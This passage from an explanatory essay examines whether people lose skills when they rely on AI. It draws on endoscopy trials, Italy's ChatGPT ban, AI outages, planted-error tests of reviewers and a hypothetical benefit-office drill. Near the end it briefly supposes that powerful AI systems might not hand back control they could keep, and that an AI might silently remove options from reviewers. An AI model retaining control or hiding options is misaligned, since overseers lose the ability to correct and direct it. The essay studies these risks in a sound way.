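Some of the drop may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The highest starting rate at any clinic, 39.7%, fell by 12 percentage points. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per procedure did not change.

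A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of procedures before, 31.5% during and 30.0% after. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before and 27.2% after. The uncertainty range for that change runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2, so it includes a loss almost as large as the Polish estimate.

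The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the experienced Norwegian doctors did their final procedures an average of about four months after their procedures with AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is removed. If so, endoscopists recover well, but neither team followed the same doctors through both a decline and a recovery.

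Doing that would take a lot of patients. Estimating a detection rate of 28% to within 3 points takes about 900 colonoscopies, or two months' work for the four Polish clinics even at their busier pace, so they would miss a faster recovery.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after clinics adopted AI. However, doctors may improve with experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

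In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, to go four working days without chatbots. Tasks took longer than the participants expected. They dropped some, postponed others until the study ended and accepted lower standards in their writing. Some asked other people for help and found it better than the chatbot's, and several felt more ownership of what they produced.

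Four days without AI is long enough to expose dependence but too short to show recovery, because people can wait for the period to end. One student said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week, since she had never done one without ChatGPT. Studies that rely on volunteers therefore tend to miss the times when people depend on AI most.

### When access disappears without notice

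Outages and bans avoid that problem because users don't choose when they happen. On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and Italians regained access about four weeks later. Two research teams compared Italian software developers with those in nearby countries, using public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% for two business days and then recovered. Output here means the chance that a developer affiliated with an organisation published a new software release on a given day, which was only about 2.4% to begin with. Three broader measures of activity showed no clear change.

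Kreitmeir and Raschky's revised paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), reached a different conclusion from the earlier version. They analysed more than 36,000 users and found that Italy's ChatGPT ban had no overall effect on experienced developers. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the ban. The researchers think ChatGPT's mistakes may have been slowing them down.

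*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 developers for four months, including the whole ban and the four weeks after it. Productivity fell by 6.4%, and less experienced developers lost the most. Developers' use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%, which suggests that they were learning less. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days is too short a period to reveal such effects, because programmers write, test and revise their work over weeks.

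Even the longer study is a weak guide to what would happen now. ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, so developers still had the habits they had formed without it. Other AI tools remained available, and more people in Italy used location-hiding software to get around the block.

More recent evidence comes from outages. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 failures at 30 AI providers and compared them with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain where automated programs trade. The blockchain records when operators release new trading programs and when existing programs trade. The table shows how many operators released a new program around an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, relative to the usual number, which is set to 1.

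| Day | Operators releasing a program | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 0.67 | 0.49–0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57–1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51–0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90–1.69 |

Programs that were already running continued as normal. Wu attributes the second dip to the loss of work that developers would have written on the day of the outage and released two days later. The rebound on day three could be chance, but it is consistent with developers finishing delayed work once the AI was back. It doesn't show that they could have finished that work without the AI.

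The steady trading also shows how an AI outage can give false comfort. If AI had written an agency's payment software, payments would continue during an outage, and nobody would discover until the software broke that the staff could no longer repair it.

AI can also leave people more capable. Wu cites a study of customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months. When the assistant went down, they kept their faster pace, apparently because they had learned from it.

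### Mistakes planted on purpose

Switching off the AI shows whether people can still do the work, but most people who work with AI review its output instead. A reviewer who approves everything unread leaves the same record as one who checks carefully and agrees. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes sending reviewers cases that they ought to flag and counting how many they miss. The override rate also depends on how many errors the AI makes, but here the tester knows how many errors there are, so the count measures only the checking. Airports test baggage screeners similarly by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags.

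People miss many errors even when errors are common. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a 2024 experiment by Kabir and colleagues on ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions. About 52% of the answers were wrong, and people who read them overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Kabir and colleagues knew which answers were wrong, so they could measure missed errors as they would have if they had planted them.

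Today's systems make far fewer mistakes, but this may make the remaining ones harder to catch because a reviewer who has seen a thousand correct answers has good reason to expect another.

Expecting help may reduce attention too. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was helping them, and another in which doctors reading breast scans detected less when they expected AI support.

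Planting errors to test whether reviewers catch them can make the reviewers more alert. If an AI system makes one mistake in 200 cases and the tester plants another in every 50, reviewers meet five times as many errors as usual and may catch a larger share of them. Planted errors therefore have to be rare, but a test with few of them is imprecise. With 50 a year, an organisation could detect a drop in the share caught from 80% to 60%, but probably not a drop to 70%. The errors should also be equally hard to spot each year, and the tester must withdraw any missed errors before they harm someone.

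### A yearly drill in one office

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations "benchmark reversibility capacity", which means assessing whether they could restore human decision-making if people began to lose influence faster. To be able to do this, organisations would need to keep expertise, knowledge of how the institution works, and ways for people to deliberate together. Boudreaux told RAND that the researchers are also developing "agency audits", which would assess how each new AI model might affect human decisions.

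Such a benchmark could be run in a hypothetical housing-benefit office where AI drafts every decision and caseworkers approve it. Once a year the director picks one team of ten at random and switches off its AI for ten working days. The other teams keep using theirs, like the untreated lake in the Wisconsin experiment, so that a surge in difficult claims doesn't distort the comparison. Officials from another office then check a sample of decisions without knowing which team made them.

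| What the office records | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Claims decided per day with AI | 100 | 150 |
| Claims decided on the first day without AI | 40 | 30 |
| Claims decided on the tenth day without AI | 70 | 36 |
| Unaided decisions that the checkers would reverse | 5% | 9% |
| Planted errors caught during the year | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Time from the order until the AI is off | 2 hours | 3 days |

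An ordinary performance report would contain only the first row, and by that measure the office has improved by 50%. The other rows all show a decline.

Suppose the team decided 75 claims a day before it had AI. In the first year, its shortfall from that level shrinks from 35 claims to 5 over nine days, halving about every three days. In the third year, it shrinks only from 45 to 39 over nine days, and at that pace it would take almost nine weeks to halve. The nine-week estimate is rough because a daily count of 30 varies by five or six through chance alone, so the team may not be recovering at all.

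The test in the last row checks the organisation rather than the caseworkers. A three-day delay could mean that nobody knew who had the authority to give the order, or that other software had come to depend on the AI.

The office could also run a test without switching anything off. Boudreaux sets out ideas before consulting an AI model, for fear of accepting whatever it offers. Caseworkers could likewise decide a few claims a week before seeing the AI's draft, and the office could count how often they abandoned a correct decision after seeing it.

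During a drill, the team working without AI builds up a backlog, and claimants may wait longer. In a hospital, a long drill could injure patients, although short periods like those in the Polish clinics are acceptable where unaided work is still a normal standard of care. The drill also gives the team practice, which makes it less typical of the other teams, so the director should choose a different team each year.

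### What a drill can miss

In a drill, the director orders staff to take over from the AI, and they know it will be back in two weeks. A real reversal might have to overcome managers, suppliers or politicians who benefit from the system. No drill can test whether powerful AI systems would hand back control they could keep.

Staff may also notice an error and do nothing about it. A reply to *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that people may not act because they fear liability, and that organisations can respond slowly even to failures they have correctly identified. The benefit office could partly test this by recording what happened after a caseworker flagged each planted error and how long the correction took. For a whole country, elections are the closest equivalent, because a government that loses is supposed to leave.

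Testers can also plant only the errors they can think of, and according to the same reply, they will concentrate on failures that are expected and easy to set up. Such tests work badly against agenda control, because reviewers never see the options that an AI system has removed. To catch mistaken removals, somebody has to review a random sample of what the system discarded.

A small test may reveal little about a large failure. In the standard model of a tipping point, the recovery rate after a small push can be used to calculate how large a shock would tip the system. No such formula predicts from a drill in one team how people would cope with an outage that stops every team at once, when no colleagues can take the urgent cases. Some of the yeast populations in the laboratory experiments were stable from day to day but died out after a single salt shock.

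Reversal can also become too expensive, even if it remains possible. In the first year of the example, the team handles 100 claims a day with AI and could handle 75 without it, so returning permanently to human decisions would take a third more staff. By the third year it would take twice as many staff, even if the caseworkers had kept all their old skills, because the AI has improved.

Individuals face the same choice. One participant in the South Korean study used to consider using chatbots cheating, but now believed that people who avoid them only hurt themselves. The model of shrinking general knowledge described earlier comes from *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026). In it, each person gains from relying on accurate AI while everyone shares the loss of common knowledge, so nobody has much reason to be the first to stop.

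A public agency has more freedom than a company to pay for reserve capacity, because it won't lose its customers to a faster rival. If the benefit office in its third year had people decide a fifth of all claims without AI, it would need about twelve caseworkers instead of ten. That would cost much less than doubling the staff later, and it would keep some caseworkers practised enough to train the rest.
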